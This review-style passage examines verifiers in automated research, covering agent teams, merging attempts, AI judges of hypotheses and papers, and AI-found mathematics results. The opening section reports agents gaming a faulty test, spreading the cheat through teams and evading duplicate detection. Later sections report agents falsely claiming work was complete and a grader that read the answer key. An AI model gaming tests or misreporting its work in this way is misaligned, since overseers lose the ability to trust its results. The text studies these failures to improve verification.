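When agents copy whatever a verifier accepts, they also copy its mistakes. Suppose a verifier has a 5% chance of accepting a flawed result at each of ten stages. A team that always builds on the accepted result ends up with at least one flaw 40% of the time. Five agents working separately each run the same risk, but if their errors are independent, all five have a flaw only about 1% of the time.

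*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this danger in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs for problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. A program could pass only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. The agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

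Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' programs, which showed whether the automatic tests had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated wrote their own programs instead of copying a teammate's code, so a search for duplicate code would not have caught them.

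Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Agents may have treated acceptance as permission to cheat, but they also learned from the record how to pass a test that no correct program could pass.

The timing of warnings mattered. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unmarked cheat, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six others, one planted cheater led to 30% of agents cheating after three more rounds. Warnings kept this to 12%. No agents in these networks cheated on a second problem.

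The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other models from the same developer may not do the same, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

Vaid's experiments are a severe test because the verifier rejected all honest work. In most research, honest attempts can also score well, so agents have less reason to cheat. Making the attempts independent would not have solved the problem either. If each of 20 independent agents has a 7% chance of cheating and only cheating attempts pass, best-of-N selects a cheating attempt 77% of the time. But about 19 of the 20 attempts would be honest, and their failure on the same test could alert a reviewer. Once cheating has spread through a team, few honest failures remain to alert anyone.

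The teams in Park and colleagues' experiment and in Vaid's both built on what the verifier accepted. A higher score in the packing task meant real progress, but a passed test in Vaid's task meant the agent had cheated. Attempts that share results therefore need a more reliable verifier than independent attempts do, because one false acceptance can affect every later attempt.

### Merging compared with picking

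Merging combines finished attempts, including proofs, programs and plans. Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, compared it with other methods at about the same cost per problem, using 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The same model made the attempts, judged them for best-of-N and merged them. Meng and Zhang did not run any programs before the final scoring, so the model had no test results to guide it.

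| Problems and model | One attempt | Vote | Best-of-N | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, Gemma 4 31B | 42.7% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 60.7% |
| Exam, GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% | 52.7% |
| Exam, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0% | 65.3% | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| Programs, Gemma 4 31B | 81.3% | – | 78.7% | 90.0% |
| Programs, GPT-OSS-120B | 86.7% | – | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Programs, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.7% | – | 99.3% | 98.7% |

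Merging did much better than picking with Gemma, which did worse when it picked among several attempts than when it made only one. Picking did better on the exam with DeepSeek, which was better at judging its own work. The other differences are too small to interpret with 50 problems. Merging is therefore most attractive when the available verifier is poor. These tests do not show whether merging would beat picking with a stronger verifier, such as a good test suite.

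Meng and Zhang's own system lets a model decide when to make new attempts, merge old ones or check an answer. It was never more than 3.3 points behind the best method in the table. This consistency is useful when a user does not know which method suits a model.

### When merging helps and when it loses a correct attempt

The result of merging depends heavily on how many of the attempts are correct. Farmanfarmaian gave a small model four attempts at a competition mathematics problem and compared its merged answer with a fresh attempt by the same model. The last column shows the results for a perfect verifier that picks from the four attempts.

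| Correct attempts among the four | Merging | Fresh attempt | Vote | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% | 100% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% | 100% |

When all four attempts were wrong, merging sometimes produced a right answer, but reading the attempts did more harm than good. After reading them, the model wrote about 1,700 tokens on average instead of 8,300, so it may have relied on them instead of solving the problem properly. Reading attempts at unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, and the model often repeated an answer from one of them.

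With one correct attempt, merging did far better than voting but still gave a wrong answer about a third of the time. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts would beat merging here if it accepted fewer than about 19% of wrong ones, assuming independent verdicts. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) also found that merging beat an AI judge's choice by the most when only one of three attempts was correct. With two or more correct attempts, Farmanfarmaian's vote did at least as well as merging and needed no extra computation.

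Merging attempts that contain different useful parts can produce a result better than any of them. Farmanfarmaian built a task whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each given in a different wrong attempt. Merging succeeded 77% of the time, and a fresh attempt never did. Such cases seem less common in ordinary problems. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), merging produced a right answer from entirely wrong inputs on only about 1% of questions.

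The evidence for proofs is also mixed. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad mathematics that had failed to prove 47 problems in its first round. For each problem, the developers chose four promising and dissimilar proofs and had the model summarize their useful steps and flaws before writing a new proof. They compared this with revising single proofs separately. Each method led to accepted proofs for 22 problems, 21 of which were the same, so they kept the simpler method.

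### Repeated merging

One round of merging can leave many attempts unread or lose a good one. *Recursive self-aggregation*, introduced in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025), merges attempts over several rounds. Each round replaces the current attempts with the same number of new ones, each made by merging a random group of the current attempts. The paper keeps these groups smaller than the full set of attempts to preserve variety.

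Merging can make a rare correct attempt more common. If groups contain K attempts, each attempt appears in K groups on average. If merging preserves a lone correct attempt with probability s, the next round contains about K × s correct attempts descended from it, so their number tends to grow if s is larger than 1/K. With groups of four and the 67% success rate from Farmanfarmaian's experiment, one correct attempt in a population of eight becomes about 2.7 in the next round.

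In *Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026), merging attempts often turned a correct minority answer into the majority answer. One model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 23% to 62% after it read attempts from several models. But wrong attempts by weaker models sometimes misled a stronger one. *SPIRAL* (2026) found that additional computation improved recursive self-aggregation more than it improved voting, especially when the model had been trained to merge attempts.

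Wrong answers can spread through the population in the same way. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) tested recursive self-aggregation with three models on three sets of problems. Depending on the combination, 61% to 89% of runs got stuck within four rounds, meaning they kept producing similar answers. Rance and colleagues estimate that escaping from wrong answers could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points across this and two other methods of repeated revision.

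Switching between models during a run lowered the share of runs that became stuck by 21 percentage points on average, because a second model could often move on from answers where the first was stuck. The runs also found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than independent attempts using the same amount of computation. Some of these answers appeared only partway through a run, so a system that keeps only the final population can lose them. Saving every attempt and checking it with a good verifier avoids this loss.

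## Experiments on judging research that no program can check

Hypotheses, research proposals and papers usually have no answer key, so the verifier has to be a person or an AI judge that reads the text. To test these verdicts, some researchers compare them with expert opinions, while others carry out the research and compare the verdicts with the results.

### Scientists' ratings of AI hypotheses

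Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-written hypotheses about the questions in their own papers. The 26 models that wrote the hypotheses saw each paper's question and background but not the scientists' own hypotheses. Each scientist received five hypotheses that differed as much as possible, and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, giving 25,139 sets of ratings.

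Models that answer without first reasoning at length wrote hypotheses similar to one another's. Reasoning models wrote more varied hypotheses, and their variety did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses.

All 26 models rarely proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed them in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human author had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did, so a verifier choosing among all their attempts could not have picked one.

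Scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought were probably true. Their willingness rose about two and a half times as much with an increase in the probability rating as with the same increase in the rating for novelty or feasibility.

AI judges agreed only weakly with these ratings. Bao and colleagues gave three models from 2025 the same instructions as the scientists, and no model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any question. If ratings are normally distributed, using a judge with a correlation of 0.35 to pick from 100 hypotheses works about as well as picking the scientists' favorite out of three. The models rated almost everything as fairly good, while scientists gave weak ideas very low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores changed little.

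The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than human ones, by 7.3 to 6.2 with one model and 6.7 to 4.4 with another, on a scale from 1 to 9. This may be a bias, but the scientists did not rate the human hypotheses, so the survey cannot show which were more novel.

Bao and colleagues then trained a small model to predict which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher. On new pairs in biology, it was right 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. The best existing reward model scored between 49% and 55%. General AI models that compared two hypotheses directly scored 53% to 61% on novelty, but their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

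For comparison, two reviewers at the same scientific conference agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time. The trained scorer exceeds this figure, but this does not show that it is a better judge than a reviewer, because the tasks differ. The scorer predicts one scientist's preferences between hypotheses about a single paper, while the conference figure measures agreement between different reviewers about finished work.

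### Approval as a proxy

A scorer trained on ratings learns what scientists approve of, which may differ from what is true or useful. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but were still more willing to pursue them. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses in general, although they did not rate them lower in quality. Best-of-N with a scorer that copies these preferences would favour familiar ideas, and would do so more strongly with more attempts.

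This bias makes other studies harder to interpret. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write research proposals from literature up to 2025 and compared them with papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that these ideas were weak directions rather than missed opportunities. They may be right, but experts who prefer familiar ideas would also rate such proposals poorly.

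Experts also often disagree with each other. In *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024), six experts rated 22 short ideas about partial differential equations. Their agreement on feasibility was poor, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging more ratings would reduce this noise but not any bias the experts share.

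### Ideas rated and then carried out

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, expert reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the AI ideas also led to better research. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, judged the papers and code.

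| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on all four measures before the research was done, and lower on all four afterwards. The human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. But the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure, so the original ratings clearly favoured the AI ideas too much.

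The fall seems to have happened mainly because reviewers of an unexecuted idea often assumed that it would work. One wrote that a proposal would deserve publication "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished work could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that almost nobody had mentioned when reviewing the ideas. The winner's curse does not explain the fall, because Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random instead of choosing the highest-rated ones.

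Six of the AI ideas also called for studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

Picking the best idea depends more on whether the early ratings put individual ideas in the right order. Early and later ratings were weakly correlated in most cases. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so picking the idea rated most exciting would have worked worse than picking at random. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 24 AI ideas.

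All the ideas were about prompting language models, and newer models may propose more practical ones. The later scores are still opinions, although the reviewers had results to base them on. Such studies are also hard to enlarge because, at the rates Si and colleagues paid, the work on each idea cost about $2,700 in wages, before computing costs and reviewers' fees.

### Predicting which idea will work

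Another approach uses results that already exist. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI papers, removed the results, and asked a language model which method had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching the literature. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time.

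Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five experts on each. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance, while the trained model was right on 64.4%. The difference is only seven pairs, so its size is uncertain. Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic in hindsight would have raised the experts' score to 60%.

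The experts' individual answers matched their majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five experts had answered by coin flip. The chance figure is this high because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts therefore agreed little beyond chance, and the agreement they had did not make them accurate.

Models without this training scored near 50%, which may reflect some real ability mixed with sensitivity to the order of the two methods, rather than guessing. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed separately each time would score only 25% under this rule.

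*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar results on 11,488 pairs of ideas from public benchmark rankings. A small trained model was right 77.1% of the time and GPT-5 61.1%. The study left out pairs with nearly equal results, which makes the task easier than choosing among many similar proposals.

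Published methods are also an unusual sample, because researchers tend to publish the ones that work. Wen and colleagues therefore tested their model on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, asking it whether each had beaten a standard method. It was right on 21 of 33, or 63.6%. Guessing by coin flip would do at least this well about 8% of the time.

Models with these accuracies help more in choosing between two ideas than in picking the best of many. If quality and predictions are normally distributed, a model that ranks 64% of random pairs correctly and picks from 100 ideas does about as well as a perfect judge picking from four. At 77%, it does about as well as a perfect judge picking from 20. Such a model is therefore more useful for choosing which ten or twenty ideas to test than for picking a single winner.

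### Ranking by pairwise contests

Some research systems rank their ideas by comparing them in pairs. The best known is Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), it works as follows:

1. One agent reviews each hypothesis.
2. A ranking agent chooses pairs to compare. It tends to match similar hypotheses, and gives priority to new ones and those with high ratings.
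3. For highly rated hypotheses, the agent simulates a scientific debate over several turns before it chooses a winner. For the others, it makes a single comparison.
4. The system updates both hypotheses' ratings with the Elo method, which comes from chess.

In the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis with rating A should beat one with rating B with probability

1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

After each contest, the winner gains K × (1 − its probability of winning), and the loser drops by the same amount. The constant K sets how fast ratings change. For example, a hypothesis rated 1,200 has a 24% chance of beating one rated 1,400. If K is 32, it gains about 24 points if it wins and drops about 8 if it loses.

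Comparing pairs avoids the problem of AI judges giving almost every idea a similar score. Elo ratings also don't require matching every hypothesis with every other, which would take 4,950 contests for 100 hypotheses. But an Elo rating only estimates how often the judge prefers a hypothesis. If the judge favours confident writing over substance, running more contests measures that preference more precisely but doesn't correct it. General AI models matched scientists' novelty preferences on only 53% to 61% of Bao and colleagues' pairs, so a high rating from such a judge is weak evidence that a hypothesis is novel.

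The ratings therefore need a check from outside the tournament. Co-Scientist can use reviews by human experts. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a biology system that uses Elo ratings only to decide what to test first. In each round, the system tests the four highest-rated hypotheses against patient data. It first checks whether the data can be used to test the hypothesis, then reports the direction, size and uncertainty of the effect, even if the effect is opposite to the prediction. The results cannot show whether the ranking was any good, because the system did not test the hypotheses it rejected.

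### AI reviewers

By one measure, AI reviewers already match people. *InsightPro*, a November 2026 study of AI research ideas, compared AI judges with three experts who scored 72 ideas on six qualities. The average correlation was 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts, and 0.57 between the experts themselves. On soundness, however, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. The 0.59 correlation is much higher than the 0.35 in Bao and colleagues' study. The judge in *InsightPro* was newer, and ideas from six systems may vary more in quality than five hypotheses about one paper, which would make them easier to rank.

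Matching human reviewers is a low standard. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that human reviewers miss most errors deliberately inserted into papers and agree with each other only weakly. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* points out that an AI judge could be more consistent than people merely because it relies on the same irrelevant features every time.

Inserting errors into papers tests AI reviewers more directly than measuring agreement does. *No. 034* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track* (Torres, 2026) describes a benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues with 357 inserted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The choice of model mattered most, with a gap of 50 percentage points between models in the share of errors found. Torres also describes an experiment in which one change to the prompt more than quadrupled the share of published papers that AI reviewers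 accepted. *No. 032* (Torres, 2026) reports that recommendations on the same papers varied by a factor of six between models.

An acceptance therefore means little unless the user knows how often that model accepts papers under that prompt. General leniency does less harm if the system picks the highest-scoring paper, because raising every score equally doesn't change the ranking. But errors that the model cannot find still affect the ranking.

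Agreement among AI judges is not strong evidence either. In *HypoKG* (2026), two AI judges scored 13,200 biomedical hypotheses, and the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.84 across questions. These correlations are about twice those between AI judges and scientists in Bao and colleagues' study. The two studies used different hypotheses, but the gap suggests that AI judges share standards that differ from scientists' standards. The two judges agreed most on whether an experiment could test the hypothesis, and least on whether the hypothesis went beyond its evidence.

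Many errors are also invisible to a reviewer who reads only the paper. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 135 submissions by nine AI agents, together with their code and results. In 90 of them the paper did not match the code, in 85 the evidence contradicted the reported numbers, and 68 falsely claimed that work was complete.

### A community of 936 agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues that compared reading papers with checking their code and data. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. People chose the topics and supplied the computers, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments studied small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

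One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which produced 1,408 reviews for about four cents each. To test referees who saw only the text, the researchers used 16 flawed drafts and a corrected version of each. The referees found the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but the referees could not tell disclosed weaknesses from hidden ones.

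If we count a paper as accepted when the referees did not raise the objection, they accepted 6 of 16 corrected papers and 5 of 16 flawed ones. Acceptance would then multiply the odds that a paper was free of the flaw by only 1.2. The sample is small, but a verifier like this would be of little use for picking the best attempt, however little compute it takes.

Checks on the code and data worked much better. Agents recomputed headline findings from the saved results and confirmed every claim they tested. An editor agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees considered major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they considered minor. So the referees were useful for suggesting what to check, even though their verdicts were unreliable.

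Reading the code also helped. When the referees were unavailable, the editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own study and withdrew it. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

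Running the code does not show whether a conclusion follows from the numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated that result as proof of no effect. Many agents also used the same families of models and had the same blind spots.

The agents produced few new ideas. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (training models on new tasks without losing old skills) with 166 human papers from leading conferences. They found that 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A solution that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies.

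This comparison exaggerates the gap, because conferences had already selected the human papers. A second comparison used 202 human preprints that had not been through this selection. On a ten-point scale, two AI judges rated the agents' papers two points higher than the preprints for rigour and 0.4 points lower for novelty. But these judges read only the text, which is an unreliable way to check papers according to the same study.

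### Carrying out every proposal

Ratings can cover thousands of ideas, but they measure the raters' taste, not how the ideas turn out. Si and colleagues measured results by having ideas carried out, but could afford only 43. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reduced the cost by having AI agents do the experiments. Six models released in 2026 read seven recent papers on language processing. Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of copies. Each time, it proposed five small experiments, ranked them and forecast their results. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, so this design, unlike the test in *CytoCoScientist*, can show whether the ranking helped.

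Three AI auditors decided which of the five completed experiments was most valuable. The proposing agent's first choice matched theirs more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that this choice was better than the experiment the agent had written first. The agents' forecasts were also no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals.

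Whether an experiment passes can also depend on the threshold for success, which agents set in advance for each experiment. Four agents proposed similar tests of one hypothesis, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three passed a threshold of 5 percentage points, but the fourth failed because its threshold was 8. Picking experiments by whether they passed would have favoured the agents with easier targets.

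Each experiment had to fit into 45 minutes on one processor, so Kanke's study provides little evidence about larger projects. The auditors' judgments of value were also ratings, though based on completed work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight AI research tasks with a measured score instead of ratings. A model designs a series of experiments, a fixed coding agent carries them out, and the model uses the results to plan the next ones. A model that matches the best human expert's score with half as much experimental computation gets a multiplier of two. Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so results from 2025 models may understate what current ones can do. The tasks test how well a model learns from experiments on a problem someone else chose, but not whether it can recognise a promising problem or idea before any results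 exist.

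## Case reports from automated mathematics and science

Mathematics has the strictest verifiers of any research field. A proof checker or a short calculation can often show whether an attempt works, so a research group can let AI systems fail thousands of times and keep only the successes.

### A counterexample that is easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

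By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample that disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions. Algebra software can check such an example by computing the determinant to confirm that it is constant, and by confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse.

Finding the counterexample is much harder than checking it. A polynomial in three variables with degree up to 4 has 35 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 105. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^50 maps to try. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in July 2026 that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Even a perfect verifier doesn't help if the generator almost never produces a correct attempt for it to pick.

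The check also can't measure a result's importance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) remarks that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains open.

### 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

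The model mostly made one attempt at each problem, and OpenAI picked among problems instead of among attempts at the same problem, so this was not best-of-N in the usual sense. About 9% of the problems led to something OpenAI published.

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it separated good manuscripts from bad ones. With so many failures, even a fairly accurate verifier would have let many wrong papers through. Suppose the model wrote a correct paper for 372 problems and a wrong one for each of the other 3,628. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct papers and 5% of wrong ones would pass 335 correct papers and 181 wrong ones, so over a third of the released papers would be wrong. If it accepted only 0.1% of wrong papers, about four would get through. The real task was probably easier, because a model often reports that it failed instead of writing a wrong paper.

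The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many errors remain, since experts can take months to check a single long proof. The papers with Lean code are less likely to be wrong. Xena's count gives about 250 papers, or 35% of the release, with a computer-checked main result, after excluding those whose code does not state the main theorem. People or AI judges have to check the others by reading them carefully.

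### A test with problems chosen in advance

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and counted every failure in the success rate. The researchers chose the problems in advance, allowed $300 per problem and required a formal proof of every solution. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

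That is a success rate of 3%, or roughly $10,000 per solved problem. With only two successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%, which corresponds to costs of about $80,000 down to $3,000 per solved problem. The rate is not directly comparable with the 9% in OpenAI's release, which used a stronger model and different problems, and also counted partial progress.

The paper calls for further tests of how the number of open problems solved grows with the number of attempts. Researchers have so far measured this growth mostly on benchmarks with known answers.

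### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI used a large group of agents on a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements, two that flows stay smooth (A and B) and two that they can break down (C and D).

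OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the work:

1. It divided agents into groups that could communicate internally, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove A or B and others C or D. Other groups worked on the remaining Millennium problems and on some easier questions.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier questions in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), can blow up.
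3. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. It moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result.
4. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used its coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on to other groups.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such guidance found a proof of C and D, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

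OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The process combined merging with picking. Codex merged partial results during the search, and Lean verified the final proof.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would take a person about 700 years to read without a break, so nobody could have reviewed all the work that led to the proof. But Lean only had to check the final proof. Earlier decisions, such as which problem to focus on and which insights to share, relied on less strict judgment by people and models. A mistake in those decisions could have wasted millions of dollars, but it could not have made a wrong proof pass Lean. A research system can therefore use an unreliable verifier to guide its search if a strict one checks the result.

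Outside information also guided the search. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later learned that the rumours were related to work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge on the Euler equations. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models. Without the rumours, another group with equally good agents might have spread them over more problems for longer.

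### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses an exact score throughout the search. It works in a loop:

1. The user provides a starting program and a function that scores programs automatically.
2. A language model reads some of the better programs found so far and proposes a change.
3. The system runs the changed program and records its score.
4. It keeps promising programs, including some that differ from the current best, and returns to step 2.

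One early success was a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications. A well-known method from 1969 takes 49. Anyone can check such a result by expanding the formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication.

The loop can reach solutions that best-of-N almost never would. Suppose a good program needs five separate improvements, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. The chance that a single attempt finds all five is one in 10 billion. If the system keeps each improvement it finds, and they must come in order, it needs about 500 attempts on average.

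This kind of search works only if each improvement raises the score. A proof checker may score a proof with one missing step no higher than a proof with ten, so the checker alone can't guide the search. AlphaEvolve is better suited to problems with a measurable quantity, such as the number of multiplications. For other problems, researchers can combine it with models that write proofs. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that used AI for mathematics, lists a 1972 question about points on a curved surface that researchers settled with AlphaEvolve and four Gemini models.

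### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean cannot detect when a formal statement fails to express its intended meaning, and even careful experts make this mistake. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalised and reviewed 50 theorems by hand, then had AI models audit the results three times. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In another seven cases, the published theorem was false as written because the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

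The same paper reports on FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements. By October 2026, its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to statements that did not match their intended meaning. If each correction applied to a different statement, about one in seven had been wrong.

Such mistakes matter more when an AI system makes many attempts. Suppose a formal statement has a loophole, and one attempt in 1,000 finds the intended proof while one in 20 finds a trivial proof through the loophole. Lean accepts both, so only about 2% of the accepted proofs answer the intended question. An unreliable verifier caps precision in the same way, but here Lean has made no logical error, and a person who notices the loophole can fix the statement and reject all the trivial proofs at once.

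Sometimes the original question is unclear too. In January 2026, Erdős problem 728 became the first problem on a public online list of Erdős's questions that an AI system had solved on its own, with no earlier solution known. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that the problem's wording on the site was vague when the AI system Aristotle proved it, and that it was unclear what Erdős had meant. A proof checker cannot resolve this ambiguity, because someone has to choose an interpretation before writing the formal statement.

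Even an official problem statement can mean less than readers assume. Statements A and C of the Navier–Stokes problem could both have been true, even though they look like opposites. A concerns fluids with no outside force, while C allows any smooth force. OpenAI's proof of C uses such a force, so it does not show that a fluid can blow up without one. Tao reported in November 2026 that Buckmaster and Alpöge had since proved that it can.

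### Expert review of proofs written in prose

If nobody has formalised a proof, experts have to read it. In early 2026, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, on 700 Erdős problems that a database listed as open. An AI verifier screened the answers, and experts then reviewed the ones that passed.

The project settled the status of 13 problems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs. Aletheia had found some of the 13 answers in older papers, and the database had no confirmation that all 700 problems were open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits Aletheia with solving four open problems on its own, or 0.6% of the 700.

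When only four of 700 answers are correct, screening has to be very accurate. An AI verifier that accepted every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones would pass about 35 wrong answers along with the four correct ones. This can still be worthwhile, because experts then have about 39 answers to read instead of 700. The verifier does not need to choose the final result as long as experts are willing to check the answers it passes.

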